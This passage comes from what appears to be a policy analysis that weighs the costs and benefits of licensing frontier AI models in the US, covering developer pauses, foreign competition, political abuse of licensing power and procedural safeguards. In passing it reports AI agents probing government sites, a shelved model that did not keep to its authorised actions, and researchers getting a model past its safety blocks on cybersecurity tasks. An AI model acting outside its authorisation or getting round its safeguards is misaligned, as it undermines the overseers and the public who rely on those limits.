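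In the extreme-loss scenario, that is worth $960 million a year, more than twice the cost of a 30-day review of two models. In the ordinary-loss scenario, it is worth $96 million, less than the cost of the office and applications. Even if the licence covered ten models that accounted for all of the risk, it would remove only 16 percent of that risk, far less than the 50 percent that the $5 billion version must remove to break even in the extreme-loss scenario.

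The 40 percent is especially hard to estimate, and developers showed considerable restraint in 2026. OpenAI paused for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI stopped training its latest models, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026).

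OpenAI also shelved the public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do. Keeping it from the public in October would not count as a benefit of a licence, because OpenAI had already decided not to release it. Only a licence for training or testing, rather than release, could have required the training pauses or prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test.

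If developers held back nine in ten of the models that reviewers would refuse, the 40 percent would fall to 10 percent. The licence would then remove only 2.4 percent of the risk, a reduction worth $240 million a year in the extreme-loss scenario. Even a 14-day review of two models would cost slightly more than that.

Competition could weaken this restraint. Common Dreams reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade and can't cancel about 80 percent of it, so a long pause would be very expensive. If rivals released models like the one OpenAI shelved and took its customers, OpenAI might release the next such model it develops. If developers would otherwise have released 80 percent of the models that reviewers catch, the licence would remove 19.2 percent of the risk, worth $1.92 billion a year in the extreme-loss scenario. Because the licence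 would bind every US developer, it would also protect cautious companies from losing customers to careless competitors.

A licence requirement doesn't bind foreign developers. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) argues that limits on US releases risk helping Chinese rivals develop and sell competing models. If a foreign company releases an equally dangerous model three months after a US model is refused a licence, the refusal has only postponed the danger. The delay can still be useful if it gives hospitals and power companies time to fix their software, but the licence requirement should get credit only for the harm prevented in those months and by those repairs.

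The 2026 pauses are also an unreliable baseline for voluntary restraint, because they came after the government had forced Fable 5 offline and delayed GPT-5.6. Developers may have held back partly because they feared the same treatment, so some of the apparently voluntary restraint may be an effect of the unofficial licensing system.

The same question applies to the Fable 5 shutdown. Officials acted after reports that researchers at Amazon had got the model to perform cybersecurity tasks its safeguards were meant to block. Anthropic replied that other available models could already perform the same tasks, and over a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. If they were right, the shutdown removed little risk.

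### The power to refuse

A licence gives companies a reason to please whoever issues it. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives the Republican Party early access to a new model before an election and denies it to the Democrats, or that holds back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. The Center accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But the Defense Department was already in a legal fight with the company, and without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether that affected the decision.

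Opponents of licensing expect this problem under any president. The James Madison Institute argues that a regulatory choke point will inevitably become a tool of political power. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute worries that developers could have to withdraw their models because they are out of favour.

Officials' decisions on chip exports have already raised similar suspicions. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the case went to the Justice Department after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the commerce secretary's family influenced his decisions. A department spokesman said it had followed proper procedure.

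Licensing can also let officials control speech, for instance by approving a chatbot only if it avoids certain political subjects. Mark and Scher think the US Constitution probably protects what people write with a model's help, but not the model's weights. They consider testing whether a model will help make a biological weapon closer to regulating conduct than to regulating speech, and compare it with the Chinese model DeepSeek R1's refusal to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests. The line between conduct and speech isn't always clear, because most safety tests examine text, and training a model to avoid dangerous answers can change its other answers too.

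We can work out how much of this harm a licence could cause and still break even. In the extreme-loss scenario, the 30-day review of two models prevents $960 million of expected loss and costs $427 million, for a net benefit of $533 million. If officials held back a disfavoured developer's model for an extra three months each year, the delay would cost $300 million and reduce the net benefit to $233 million. With 100 million users, the licence would then break even if the average user valued the loss of free expression at $2.33 a year. The most serious misuse should be counted in the abuse term.

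Officials can already put pressure on developers without a licensing law. Before Trump signed the order, Lawfare warned that without formal rules the government would get access to models through back channels. Just Security argues that a mandatory permit system would need authority from Congress, and Harvard Law Review considers export controls a strained way to restrict a model that is already public. A licensing law with clear limits might therefore give officials less discretion than they have now, provided it also stopped them from using their existing methods.

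### Safeguards against misuse

Mark and Scher list four safeguards that US courts generally require when the government licenses speech: clear standards, prompt decisions, review by a court, and a burden on the government to justify each refusal. A deadline also limits the harm from delay, especially if a developer may go ahead when officials miss it.

The Atlantic Council proposes rules for emergency orders against models already in public use. The government would publish its criteria, make a written finding of broad and ongoing harm, and notify Congress within 48 hours. Companies could appeal, and an order would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence. If a model is worth $100 million a month, the expiry date would limit the cost of a single unjustified order to about $100 million. The Atlantic Council also suggests having one agency test models and another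 enforce restrictions, which would make it harder for a few officials to punish a company on their own.

The Center for American Progress would add mandatory disclosure and possibly a power for Congress to overrule a restriction. Anthropic's draft would leave the decision to a judge and allow only the Commerce Department to ask for a halt. This is a strong protection against favouritism, although Anthropic would also benefit from it.

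Safeguards also make some justified refusals harder. Suppose judges allow a fifth of the dangerous models that officials would have refused. The risk reduction then falls from 9.6 to about 7.7 percent, which increases the expected loss by $192 million a year in the extreme-loss scenario. The safeguards are still worthwhile if they prevent all $300 million of the cost of politically motivated delay, but not if they prevent only half of it and have no other benefit.
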